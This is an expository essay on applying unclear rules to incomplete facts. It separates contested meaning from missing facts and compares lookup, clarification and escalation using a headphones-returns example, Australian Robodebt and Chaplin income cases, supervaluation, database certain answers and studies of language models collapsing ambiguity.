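# Facts first or meaning first: ordering remedies when an unclear rule meets incomplete facts

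## Two gaps in applying a rule, and who can close each

To apply a written rule, such as a park ordinance, a returns policy or a hospital's visiting rules, a person or software agent must decide whether a particular case belongs to the class of things or acts the rule describes. This usually takes no thought. When it is difficult, there are two possible reasons, which can occur together. Whoever applies the rule may not know enough about the case, or the rule's words may have more than one defensible meaning and nobody with authority has chosen between them.

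Lawyers have long made roughly this distinction between questions of fact and questions of law, and common law trials often give the first to a jury and the second to a judge. An AI agent that handles refunds or bookings under a company's policy meets the same two gaps without that division of labour. It can search records, ask the customer and, usually, ask somebody in the organisation who can say what the policy means. Asking the customer what the policy means, or asking the policy's author whether the customer's parcel arrived damaged, doesn't help because the person asked cannot answer the question.

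### Open texture

The standard example of an unclear rule is a hypothetical ban on taking a vehicle into a public park, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that people can communicate with a general word only if it has a core of settled instances, but that around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Deduction alone cannot settle these cases. Getting from "no vehicles" to a verdict on roller skates requires a further premise about whether roller skates are vehicles for the purpose of this rule. So, Hart wrote, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the words cover the case.

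In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this condition "open texture" and attributed it to rule-makers' limited foresight as well as to the limits of language. Rule-makers cannot know every combination of circumstances that will arise, so they have not fully settled what they want. His example is a toy car with an electric motor. The people who banned vehicles from the park had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they decided that quiet was worth the loss of those. They never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children who would ride the toy, so there is no earlier decision to find, and somebody has to make one when the toy arrives. Rules of interpretation reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it, since they too consist of general words.

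Hart took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced it in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define his idea in *Open Texture and Analyticity*: a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. In Waismann's best-known example, a chemist finds a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. Nobody has ever had to say whether such a substance is gold. Waismann wrote that we can never rule out "some unforeseen situation arising in which we shall have to modify our definition".

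He distinguished open texture from vagueness. Words like "heap" and "pink" are vague because their use already fluctuates, and a more exact rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. A more exact rule does not remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance what doubts will arise. A shop can write a page-long definition of "unused" that settles every doubt its staff can think of, and still come across a product that the definition does not clearly include or exclude.

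Scholars dispute whether Hart and Waismann were describing the same thing. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they were not, because Waismann was attacking a theory of meaning, while Hart's open texture is closer to what legal scholars usually discuss as vagueness in the law. The dispute matters little to someone applying a policy, who can take open texture broadly as the property of a rule's words that leaves their application unsettled in some cases, including cases nobody foresaw.

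A different challenge to Hart, aimed at the settled core itself, matters more in practice. The legal theorist Lon Fuller asked about a truck, in perfect working order, that serves as a memorial in the park. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech. But *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for. If Fuller was right, more than one account of a rule may be defensible even when its wording looks clear.

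There is some evidence, though, that people can find many of the unclear parts of a policy by reading it through. Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, asked 26 participants to mark the open-textured terms in legal text and compared their markings in pairs. Agreement averaged 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and reaches 1 when two people agree completely. For the simpler job of flagging clauses that contain such terms, four annotators did about as well as a group with twenty more. But two people can agree that a term is open-textured and still disagree about how to interpret it.

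### A missing fact and a contested meaning

A reading is a defensible account of what a rule requires, precise enough to give an outcome once the facts are known. A rule has contested meaning when it has two or more readings and no authority has chosen between them. A missing fact is something about the case that the agent does not yet know and that at least one reading makes relevant. A fact is material under a reading if it can change the outcome that reading gives.

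Open texture therefore differs from contested meaning. A word can be open-textured for decades without causing any difficulty. Its meaning becomes contested when someone has to apply it and finds two defensible readings. Once someone with the authority to choose between them has done so, that point is settled, although the word stays open on others.

Two thought experiments can be used to tell the gaps apart. If the outcome would still be in doubt even if the agent had a complete record of every physical detail and event in the case, the rule's meaning is contested. A fact is missing if the outcome would still be in doubt when the agent instead had a settled reading of the rule. A single case can have both gaps.

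The legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin drew nearly the same distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971). Navarro (2006) lays out their scheme in *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* ("gaps of knowledge and gaps of recognition"). A judge who cannot classify a case faces a gap of knowledge if some property of the facts is unknown, and a gap of recognition if the concept in the rule is vague. On Alchourrón and Bulygin's account, jurists handle the first with presumptions, which are rules about what to assume when proof is lacking, and the second by redefining the concept.

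Navarro thinks the scheme undermines itself. Alchourrón and Bulygin treated vagueness as a kind of ignorance, as though "vehicle" had an exact boundary that we don't know. But that makes a gap of recognition also a gap in somebody's knowledge, which removes the reason for separating the two. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a related criticism of Waismann, that he doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about what we can know.

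This objection has force against a theory of vagueness, but it weakens the practical distinction much less, because that distinction depends on where the answer can come from. Even if "unused" had an exact hidden boundary, no photograph or sales record of a product would reveal it. The shop would still need somebody to say where the boundary is, and that person would not need to know anything about the particular item on the counter.

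In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021), the computer scientist John Licato tells a story that shows what happens when an agent treats the two gaps as one. A homeowners' association buys a guard robot and gives it Hart's rule, "No vehicles in the park". After several mishaps, the manufacturer installs a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of park rules in use. Then a group of people rides in on mini-mopeds. The network's confidence that each moped is a vehicle is very close to 50%. The robot sends away the riders at 50.01% and ignores those at 49.99%. The association's technician can explain the difference (perhaps the colour of a moped, or its noise) but cannot justify it. The robot treated the problem as imprecise measurement, but inspecting the mopeds more closely would not have helped, because the association had never decided whether mini-mopeds count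 as vehicles.

### Lookup, clarification and escalation

An agent facing these gaps has three remedies, and each reaches a different source.

Lookup means getting a fact or a text from records, tools or documents without asking a person. An agent can look up an order history, a delivery scan or a device's activation record. It can also look up the policy itself, which is worth reading to the end because a definitions clause or a note of an earlier decision may show that the meaning was never contested. However, searching texts about the rule does not supply facts about the case. Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that, in court cases, further training on legal texts does not make a language model better at working out where somebody was on the night in question. They expect little more from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches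 a collection of documents before it answers. They also observe that the scheme they use to organise legal reasoning, Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion, has no separate element for the facts. Similarly, an agent with flawless access to its policy manual may have the rule but no facts about the customer's purchase.

Clarification means asking the user for facts or preferences that they can supply. The customer has the product in hand and knows whether a refund or an exchange would be better. Often no database holds this information.

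Escalation means passing a question or decision to a person with authority over it. A question about what the rule means goes to the policy owner, the person or body entitled to settle it, and the answer is a ruling. The policy owner is Hart's "someone" who takes responsibility for deciding. In Licato's story, the policy owner is the homeowners' association. It narrows the ban to motorised vehicles, then adds an exception for those necessary for mobility, then replaces the ban with a limit of 75 decibels and a clause on reasonable exceptions.

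Users can report facts, but they have no authority to settle what the rule means. Licato's next visitors are a charity group on motor scooters. Their leader tells the robot that each scooter emits no more than 75.1 decibels, and that the picnic must count as a reasonable exception because it is for a good cause. The robot can check the noise level with a microphone. The claim about the exception is an argument for one reading of the rule. It may be a good argument, and the robot may do well to pass it on, but the leader can't make that reading the association's rule.

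Licato wants agents to interpret unclear rules themselves. An agent would assemble the arguments for and against each interpretation, from sources such as ordinary meaning, precedent and purpose, and act on the interpretation whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat. In his story the association had left exceptions to the robot's discretion, and an agent with that kind of permission can decide without asking. Without such permission, the case for deciding alone is weaker. Linna and Linna point out that a judge may not refuse to decide because the law is unclear; the duty to give judgment comes with the office. An agent at a returns desk has no such office unless somebody confers it, and it can generally ask the policy owner. Weighing the arguments can show the agent which reading has more support and help the policy owner choose, but it does not amount to a ruling.

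### The headphones

A shop accepts returns of "unused" items. A customer writes to the shop's software agent to return a pair of headphones. The agent opens the policy, which doesn't define "unused".

Two readings are defensible. On reading A, "unused" means showing no wear. The shop can put an unmarked item back on the shelf, and for most goods, counter staff have only ever had appearance to go by. On reading B, "unused" means never switched on. People who buy new headphones expect to be the first to use them, and a pair someone else wore for a weekend is second-hand however clean it looks.

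When the shop wrote its policy, its staff may never have noticed that "unused" could mean either "without wear" or "without use". Shapiro and Roberts remark that open texture often comes to light when something people took for granted about a word's normal use stops being true. They borrow the example of "mother", which caused little trouble until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum and another to carry the child. Something similar has happened to "unused" on a smaller scale. When products kept no record of their own use, people treated an item without wear as an item without use. These headphones register their first activation, so a pair without wear can now be shown to have been used.

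The material fact depends on which reading is correct. Under reading A, it is the condition of the headphones, so the agent needs a photo from the customer (clarification). Under reading B, it is whether anyone has switched them on, so the agent needs the activation log (lookup). To learn which reading holds, the agent must ask the policy owner (escalation). None of these remedies can replace another. A photo of spotless ear pads doesn't show whether someone used the headphones last weekend, the log doesn't record scratches, and the policy owner can choose between A and B without knowing about this customer.

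One sensible plan is meaning first: get the ruling, then seek only the fact that matters under it. If the policy owner chooses B, the agent doesn't need to ask the customer for a photo. Another is facts first, which means gathering the facts and seeking a ruling only if the case still needs one. If the photo shows no wear and the log shows no activation, the headphones are unused on either reading, and the customer gets the refund without a ruling. But if the log shows an evening's use of the same spotless headphones, A allows the return and B refuses it, so the agent still has to escalate. Until it has a ruling, the agent doesn't know which fact it needs, but it also can't tell whether it needs a ruling until it has the facts.

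## How readings select facts, and how facts support readings

The agent in the headphones case can start on either gap, even though each seemed to depend on filling the other first. The facts that a reading makes material are mostly about the customer's headphones, while the facts that help show which reading is right are mostly about the shop. The agent can therefore look into the shop's habits before it knows anything about the headphones, or look into the headphones first.

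### From a reading to its material facts

In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the US Supreme Court gave a well-known statement of how law selects facts. Liberty Lobby and its founder had sued a magazine and its publisher for libel over articles that portrayed the group and its founder as neo-Nazi and racist. The defendants asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute about a material fact. The court explained that "the substantive law will identify which facts are material", so only a dispute that might change the outcome under that law can force a trial.

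The libel law in the case shows how a legal standard determines which facts matter. The trial court had classed the plaintiffs as public figures for the purposes of the suit. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, so the defendants' state of mind was material. The writer of the two longer articles swore that he had researched them at length and believed them accurate. The plaintiffs answered that his sources were patently unreliable, and that an editor had called the articles "terrible" and "ridiculous" before publication. Had the plaintiffs been private citizens, American law could have let them win by proving a lesser fault, such as carelessness. The reliability of his sources would then have mattered in itself, and not only as evidence of what he believed.

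The court also distinguished materiality from strength of proof. A fact can be plainly material even when the evidence for it is too weak to justify a trial. Similarly, if "unused" means never switched on, as in reading B, then whether the headphones were switched on is material, even if the only evidence is a corrupted activation log. The condition of the ear pads is immaterial under that reading, even if a sharp photo shows it clearly.

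*Anderson* took the governing law as given. When a rule's meaning is contested, an agent has no single governing rule yet, so it has to run the materiality test under each reading and keep a separate list of facts for each. For the headphones, wear goes on the list for reading A and activation on the list for reading B. If the policy also sets a 30-day limit, the date of purchase goes on both lists.

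A reading also determines how much detail the agent needs about a fact. Suppose a third reading lets a customer try the headphones briefly but not wear them for an evening. A log that shows only whether anyone has ever switched them on would be enough for reading B but not for this one, which depends on how long they were used. The Australian cases below depended on a similar difference.

### From facts back to a reading

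It helps to separate three groups of facts here, because they bear on meaning in different ways.

Facts about the case, such as the condition of this pair of headphones, decide the outcome once a reading is settled. They provide almost no evidence about which reading is right, since the shop wrote its policy before this customer bought anything. They can reveal that the meaning is contested, as when the headphones are spotless but the log shows an evening's use. They can also distort a person's judgment about the meaning, which is a reason to be careful about who sees them and when.

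Facts about usage and purpose concern how people used the rule's words or why they made the rule. The shop may define "unused" in its warranty terms, or the manager who drafted the policy may have written an email about complaints from people who received second-hand goods. The agent can often look up such facts.

Facts about consequences concern what each reading would cause across many cases, such as how much stock the shop would write off under B or how many buyers would unknowingly get a used pair under A. These facts help show which reading is better. They are evidence of what the author intended only if we also assume that the author wanted a workable policy.

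Courts have had to decide what status such supporting facts have in patent law. *Teva v. Sandoz*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015, concerned a patent on a way of making the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone. The patent described an ingredient with a molecular weight of 5 to 9 kilodaltons. Because the ingredient contains molecules of many sizes, chemists can give its weight as that of the most common molecule, as a plain average, or as an average that counts heavier molecules for more. Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the patent was invalid because it did not make clear which measure it used. After hearing expert witnesses, the trial judge accepted the Teva expert's account of how a chemist would understand one of the patent's figures, and concluded that the patent referred to the weight of the most common molecule.

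The Supreme Court held that the meaning of a patent claim is a legal question, but that a judge may have to make "subsidiary" findings of fact to answer it, for instance about how specialists used a term at the time. An appeal court must accept those findings unless they are clearly wrong, but it decides the legal question afresh. (When in a lawsuit a judge should interpret the patent is a separate procedural matter.) A subsidiary finding may not settle the meaning. When the case returned to the appeal court, that court accepted the finding about how chemists would understand the figure, but still held the patent too indefinite to be valid.

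### The restocking calculation

The agent can assign a weight to evidence about usage and purpose. Suppose that after reading the policy, it puts the probability that the shop intended reading A at 0.6 and reading B at 0.4. It can then look up whether the shop restocks opened units as new. The agent estimates a probability of 0.8 that a shop that cares only about visible wear would do this, and 0.3 for a shop that means "never switched on".

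Imagine a hundred shops that fit this description. Sixty of them intended A, and 48 of those restock opened units. Forty intended B, and 12 of those restock. So 60 shops restock, and 48 of the 60 intended A:

P(A | restocks) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8

The other 40 shops do not restock, and 12 of them intended A:

P(A | does not restock) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3

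The size of the shift depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one reading than the other. If the shop's margins are so thin that it would restock with probability 0.7 even if it meant B, learning that it restocks raises P(A) only from 0.6 to about 0.63. A photo of this customer's spotless headphones shouldn't change P(A), because it is equally likely under both readings. This comparison gives the agent a fairly simple test of whether a fact supports a reading or merely becomes material under one.

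At 0.8, the agent has a decent guess about the shop's intention but no ruling. The rule-makers may never have considered the question, as with Hart's toy car, and then there is no intention to estimate. The figure is at most a forecast of what the policy owner would say if asked.

The other difficulty is that the policy owner is free to choose the less probable reading. The shop's restocking practice suggests that it meant A, but it also means that under A somebody will pay full price for headphones a stranger wore last weekend. A policy owner who hears this may well pick B and stop the restocking too. Whether or not the agent predicted this, it had no authority to make the change. It can use the calculation to anticipate the policy owner's decision and to choose which evidence to pass on.

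### The Australian income-support debts

Australia has had a decade-long dispute over a rule whose reading determined which records the government needed. Several of its income-support payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Until December 2020, the provision for youth allowance, a payment for students and young jobseekers, counted income in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received".

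From July 2015 to November 2019, the government ran an automated debt-collection system known as Robodebt. The system averaged a person's income from tax records evenly across the fortnights in a period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person could face a debt. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the comparison shows $500 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits.

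The law tested fortnightly income, so the annual total in tax records was at best indirect evidence of the material fact, though it would have been enough if the law had tested annual income. Victoria Legal Aid describes a "reverse onus", under which the agency enforced a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, for example with old payslips or bank statements. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case about a $2,754 debt. The Canberra Times reported that officials in that case had averaged one year's income over 26 fortnights.

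The Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of the Robodebt class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million. His declaration covered only decisions that relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had probably earned at a constant rate or other support for the figure. Annual income does show fortnightly income when someone earns a steady wage. Robodebt seems to be a case of a missing fact more than a contested meaning, because the system used average income, which was convenient, in place of the material fact of what the person earned each fortnight.

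Income apportionment, an older practice, rested on a reading of the law. When a payslip covered days in two different benefit fortnights, officials divided the pay evenly among those days. In the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, ministers called this a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" that ran from the early 1990s to 2020. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) reports the department's estimate that the practice affected up to 1.7 million people and debts of about $2.9 billion between 2003 and 2020.

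The test case concerned Matthew Chaplin, who received youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working irregular shifts at a grocery store. He had mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, and in 2019 the department claimed $911.98. His payslips covered Monday to Sunday and gave his total hours but not the days he worked. His benefit fortnights ended on a Wednesday. For the week of 4 to 10 August 2014 he earned $473.55, which his employer paid on Thursday 14 August. One fortnight ended on 6 August, partway through that week, and nobody could tell how much of the week's work fell in each fortnight. The employer no longer had the records.

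Each reading of "first earned, derived or received" called for a different fact:

| Reading | Fact needed | Where the $473.55 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the payslip week (the department's old practice) | The week the payslip covers | $202.95 to the fortnight ending 6 August, $270.60 to the next |
| Earned at the end of the working week (the tribunal, 2024) | The fortnight in which Sunday fell | All to the fortnight beginning 7 August |
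| Counted only in the fortnight of the work (Chaplin, and a dissenting judge in 2025) | The days he worked | Nowhere, because the days are unknown |
| Counted at the earliest event the evidence can establish (the High Court, 2026) | The days he worked or, failing that, the payday | All to the fortnight beginning 7 August |

In July 2025 the Federal Court of Australia rejected the tribunal's reading in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2025), because a casual worker earns pay by doing the work. A majority still upheld the tribunal's debt figure of $806.16, reasoning that income of unknown date could count when received. In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia unanimously reached the same result, but read the provision itself as requiring the decision-maker to use the earliest event, whether earning or receipt, of which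 they could be satisfied.

The High Court relied on facts about purpose and consequences as well as on the wording. Chaplin cited an official memorandum from 1994, which explained that income would generally count when a person became entitled to it, regardless of when the money arrived. The judges accepted this as the general design, but could not believe that Parliament meant to exclude known income from the test whenever its exact date was lost. They also treated the difficulty of obtaining a fact, across all cases, as a reason to prefer a reading that did not need it. The law requires the department to work promptly and cost-efficiently, and in their view this counted against a reading that would require extensive inquiries.

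Justice Kennett, who dissented in the Federal Court, had objected that on the department's approach the availability of evidence affects "the content of the test itself". He thought a person's entitlement for a given fortnight had a single correct answer, which could not change because somebody lost a document. The High Court replied that the provision sets out a process for an official to follow, and that other parts of the same calculation already depend on an official's opinion. The ruling settles the law, but such a reading may still weaken the incentive to look for the better fact, although the High Court did expect officials to use further information once they obtained it. Rudge and O'Donovan, writing before the ruling, pointed out that the department had powers to demand records at the time and did not use them, and that Chaplin had no duty to note his working days.

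By then, the Parliament of Australia had passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which received assent on 4 December 2025. The Act validated past apportionment but expressly excluded Robodebt averaging. For new decisions about old employment income, it sets an order based on the information the decision-maker holds. If that information identifies the fortnight in which the person earned the income, the income counts in that fortnight. If it identifies only the pay period, the decision-maker apportions the income. If it identifies neither, the income counts in the fortnight of receipt. A payslip like Chaplin's, which gives a week but no days, would lead to apportionment, which the government had conceded two years earlier was unlawful.

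### Looking back and forth

The German legal theorist Karl Engisch gave the best-known account of how the two dependencies work together. In *Logische Studien zur Gesetzesanwendung* ("logical studies on the application of statutes", 1943), he described the lawyer's gaze as wandering back and forth between the norm and the facts. The lawyer uses each to decide what matters in the other. The agent at the returns desk does something similar when it notices the activation log, goes back to the word "unused" and finds reading B, which makes the log material.

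Neil MacCormick's *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978) distinguishes four problems that can arise along the way. A problem of proof is about what happened, such as whether anyone switched the headphones on. A problem of relevancy is about whether any rule attaches a consequence to that fact. A problem of interpretation is a choice between versions of a rule, such as A and B. A problem of classification is about whether known facts fall under the rule's term. For example, if B holds and the log shows one activation, during a test at the factory, the problem is whether that activation counts as switching on.

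MacCormick accepted that interpretation and classification are logically hard to separate, since deciding that factory tests don't count makes reading B more precise. He still distinguished them, partly because legal systems treat them differently on appeal. The distinction matters for an agent because the agent may be free to classify facts under a clear reading but not to choose the reading.

Finished judgments can make questions of law and fact look easier to separate than they were. In *LexIssue*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had legal experts label 1,303 disputed issues from 430 Chinese civil cases. The experts classed about 81% as issues of law, 11% as issues of fact and only 6% as mixed. But they worked from judgments, in which a judge had already separated the questions.

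Reasoning can be circular when the norm selects the facts and the facts shape the norm. An agent that chooses reading A because the photo shows no wear, and then ignores the log because only wear is material under A, has supported A only with a fact that A made relevant. The reasoning is no longer circular once the reading has support from elsewhere, such as the shop's practice or the effects on later buyers. The log's contents don't depend on the reading either, so an agent that opens the log because of a reading may still be surprised by what it finds.

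Justice Kennett's objection comes close to a charge of circularity, since on his account the surviving evidence helps determine the test that it must satisfy. A fair answer is that the High Court's instruction to use the earliest event that can be established is the same in every case, and the evidence changes only the result. The objection would be much stronger if an official could choose the test after seeing which one produced a debt.

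Moving back and forth between readings and facts is complete when another pass adds no new reading and no new material fact. People may still disagree at that point. The department, two tribunals and two courts considered Chaplin's payslips and produced several incompatible readings. Further study of the payslips would not have helped, and the employer had nothing more to provide, so a ruling was needed to end the disagreement.

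A ruling may still leave the agent without the fact it needs. Linna and Linna note that burden-of-proof rules resolve court cases in which the evidence is insufficient, and that an AI system that decides on weak evidence without applying them bypasses a basic part of procedural justice. A returns policy seldom says who bears the loss when a log is corrupted. If the agent asks the policy owner only whether A or B is right, and the answer is B, it may soon have to come back and ask what to do about headphones whose log it cannot read.

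## Checking whether the open questions change the outcome

Asking the policy owner for a ruling or the customer for a photo takes up their time, so an agent should first do an outcome check, which means checking whether any answer it could get would change what it does. If none would, it can decide the case with the rule still unclear or the facts still incomplete.

Write d(r, f) for the outcome that reading r gives on facts f. The agent lists the readings it considers defensible and the combinations of facts that fit what it already knows, then works out d(r, f) for each pair. For the headphones, the full table has eight cells:

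| Facts | Reading A (no wear) | Reading B (never switched on) |
|---|---|---|
| No wear, never activated | Refund | Refund |
| No wear, activated | Refund | Refuse |
| Wear, never activated | Refuse | Refund |
| Wear, activated | Refuse | Refuse |

Both readings lead to refusal for a pair that is worn and activated, so the agent can refuse it without a ruling. They lead to different outcomes for a pair that shows no wear but has an activation on its log, and for one that was scratched in a suitcase but never switched on. A policy owner who sees the row for the scratched pair may decide that reading B needs some revision.

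What the agent should do next depends on which cells are still possible. If they all contain the same outcome, it can act. If the readings agree with each other on every possible set of facts, but the outcome varies with the facts, only a fact matters. If each reading gives a single outcome whatever the facts turn out to be, but the readings differ, only the reading matters. In any other pattern, both matter. With a 30-day limit on all returns, the headphones can illustrate each of these situations:

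| What the agent knows | Outcomes still possible | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bought 90 days ago; wear and activation unknown | Refusal on both readings | Nothing |
| No wear, never activated; purchase date unknown | Refund within 30 days and refusal after, on both readings | The date |
| Bought last week; no wear, activated | Refund on A, refusal on B | The reading |
| Bought last week; no wear; log unopened | Refund on A; on B, it depends on the log | The reading and the log |

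A quick lookup can be worth doing first. In the 90-day case, the order date makes every other open question irrelevant. In the unopened-log case, both gaps matter, but the agent may not have to close both. A log with no activation would justify a refund on either reading, and a ruling for A would justify one whatever the log shows. Which to try first depends on how much effort each takes and how likely it is to settle the matter.

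The agent also has to describe outcomes in enough detail. If the shop gives cash on one reading and store credit on the other, writing "refund" in both cells hides a difference the customer cares about. When the agent explains why it is refusing the worn and activated pair, it can mention both facts. But if it tells the customer that switching headphones on makes them used, it has announced reading B without a ruling.

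### Supervaluation and certain answers

Philosophers and database researchers have each worked out an exact version of this check, for one gap each.

The philosophers' version concerns meaning. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it would be true on every admissible way of making its words completely precise, false if it would be false on every one, and otherwise neither. This approach is called supervaluation. To be admissible, a way of making the words precise must respect the connections between cases. For example, if a lightly worn pair counts as used, a heavily worn pair must too. If A and B were the only admissible ways of making "unused" precise, the word would be true of the unworn, never activated pair, false of the worn and activated one, and neither true nor false of the other two.

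Fine's account keeps classical logic. "These headphones are either unused or not unused" is true of every pair because it is true whichever precise meaning we give "unused", even when neither half of the sentence is true on its own. The agent can therefore be certain that the right outcome is either a refund or a refusal and still not know which to give. The check has to find one particular outcome that holds on every reading.

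The database version concerns missing facts. *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 16151)* (2017) defines certain answers, an idea from the late 1970s, as answers that are true in every complete database compatible with an incomplete one. If the activation log is missing, one compatible database has an activation and another has none. For a pair without wear, "unused" is therefore a certain answer under A but not under B.

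Ordinary database software doesn't compute certain answers, so an agent shouldn't assume that a lookup returns them. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) recounts earlier research showing that when values are missing, SQL, the standard query language, can return answers that are not certain and leave out answers that are. Suppose one row in the shop's table of refunds has a blank order number, and an agent that wants to avoid paying twice searches for orders with no matching refund. A common way of writing that query will return this customer's order, even though the blank row may be its refund.

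Fine varied the meaning while holding the facts fixed, and database researchers do the reverse, varying the facts for a fixed question. An agent with an unclear rule and incomplete facts has to vary both, and act only if d(r, f) is the same for every remaining pair. Combining the two ideas is a simple logical step, but neither body of work was about an agent at a returns desk. Computation is rarely a problem at that scale, since three readings and five yes-or-no facts give 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations. For large databases and complicated queries, finding certain answers can quickly become intractable.

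A less strict version of the check gives each possibility a weight. In a probabilistic database, confidence in an answer is the total weight of the possible databases that give that answer. For the unworn pair with the unopened log, reading A keeps its earlier probability of 0.6. If there is a 0.3 chance that someone switched the headphones on, whichever reading is right, a refund is correct with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. That is high, but the outcome check requires 1. Whether 0.88 is enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting.

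### Courts that assume a point without deciding it

Courts also check whether a disputed point would affect the result. If it would not, they may assume an answer or leave the point open, and decide the case on other grounds. In *K & R Contractors v. Keene* (2023), a US federal appeals court declined to consider whether the legal protections against removing certain administrative judges were constitutional, because the company that challenged them was not entitled to a remedy either way.

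The US Supreme Court has also limited this practice. Kulp (2021), in *Jurisdictional Avoidance & Steel Co*, describes how some lower courts used to skip doubts about their own jurisdiction, meaning their power to hear the case, when the rest of the case was easier and the same side would win anyway. The Supreme Court rejected this "hypothetical jurisdiction" in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) because a court that rules on the law without jurisdiction exceeds its powers, even if its answer is correct. But according to *Hypothetical Statutory Jurisdiction and the Limits of Federal Judicial Power* (2011), most lower courts read the decision narrowly and went on assuming jurisdiction when the doubt came from a statute instead of the Constitution.

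An agent should probably follow the stricter rule. It can leave the choice between A and B open when both lead to a refusal, but it can't assume that it has the authority to refuse. If the shop requires a manager to decide on returns above $200, the agent can't make that decision just because the manager would probably agree.

The jurisdiction cases also show that outcomes can easily differ even when the same side wins. A plaintiff whose case a court dismisses for lack of jurisdiction can usually try again in a court that has it, but one who loses on the merits usually cannot.

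### When a reading is missing from the table

The outcome check covers only the readings the agent has listed. If the agent has thought only of reading A, its table has one column and can't show different outcomes. The agent will refund the spotless pair even though the log shows an evening's use, or without opening the log at all, and the table won't show that it missed a question.

Even if two readings agree, a third may change the outcome. Someone might reasonably take "unused" to mean still sealed in its box. On that reading, the shop would refuse a refund for an unworn, never activated pair that the customer had unpacked, although A and B both allow it. This reading also makes the state of the seal matter, so the table needs more rows as well as another column. Another reading, which permits a brief trial, could allow a refund that A and B both refuse, if the customer switched the headphones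 on for two minutes and scuffed them while unpacking.

Language models seem prone to leaving readings out. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally discuss and contest meaning. One risk it describes is "epistemic narrowing", where the user never sees the alternatives, or sees a borderline case labelled as if it were clear. The paper accepts that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, and that choosing is not always harmful. The outcome check helps to separate harmless choices from harmful ones, since a silent choice between A and B does this customer no harm when both give a refund. But if the collapse happens before the agent draws up the table, the check can pass when it shouldn't.

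Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue conceptually, using examples. A controlled experiment by Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), reported in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, comes closer to measuring the problem. They asked models to turn requests in ordinary English into database queries. One request was for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose two films each cost $6, one for a two-day rental and the other for six days. Averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $1.50. If both rentals lasted four days, both methods would give $1.50 and the choice would not matter. The researchers wrote three versions of each request, one that left the choice open and two that each asked for one of the interpretations.

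Across 204 such sets, four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI usually computed either interpretation correctly when the request specified it. When the request left the choice open and the prompt asked for alternatives, they returned both in only 15–58% of the sets where they had shown they could compute both. In 72–94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it had computed that interpretation correctly when the request specified it.

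A change of procedure can help. Xu and colleagues had a system first decide whether a request left a choice open, then answer each interpretation in a separate call. The share of open requests for which the system covered every interpretation rose by 29 to 63 percentage points. However, the databases supplied all the facts, so the experiment tested contested meaning but not missing facts. An agent that also lacks facts has more to keep track of and may not gain as much.

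### DRIP-R and disagreement about returns

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, tested agents on a problem very close to the headphones case. They built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, including its requirement that items be in "unused condition". In one, a customer wants to return noise-cancelling headphones after testing them for about two hours. They paired each request with 10 customer personas, for 400 scenarios, and ran four models as the service agent: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model played the customer. The agent could end with a full or partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a denial or an escalation to a human, and the customer could also walk away.

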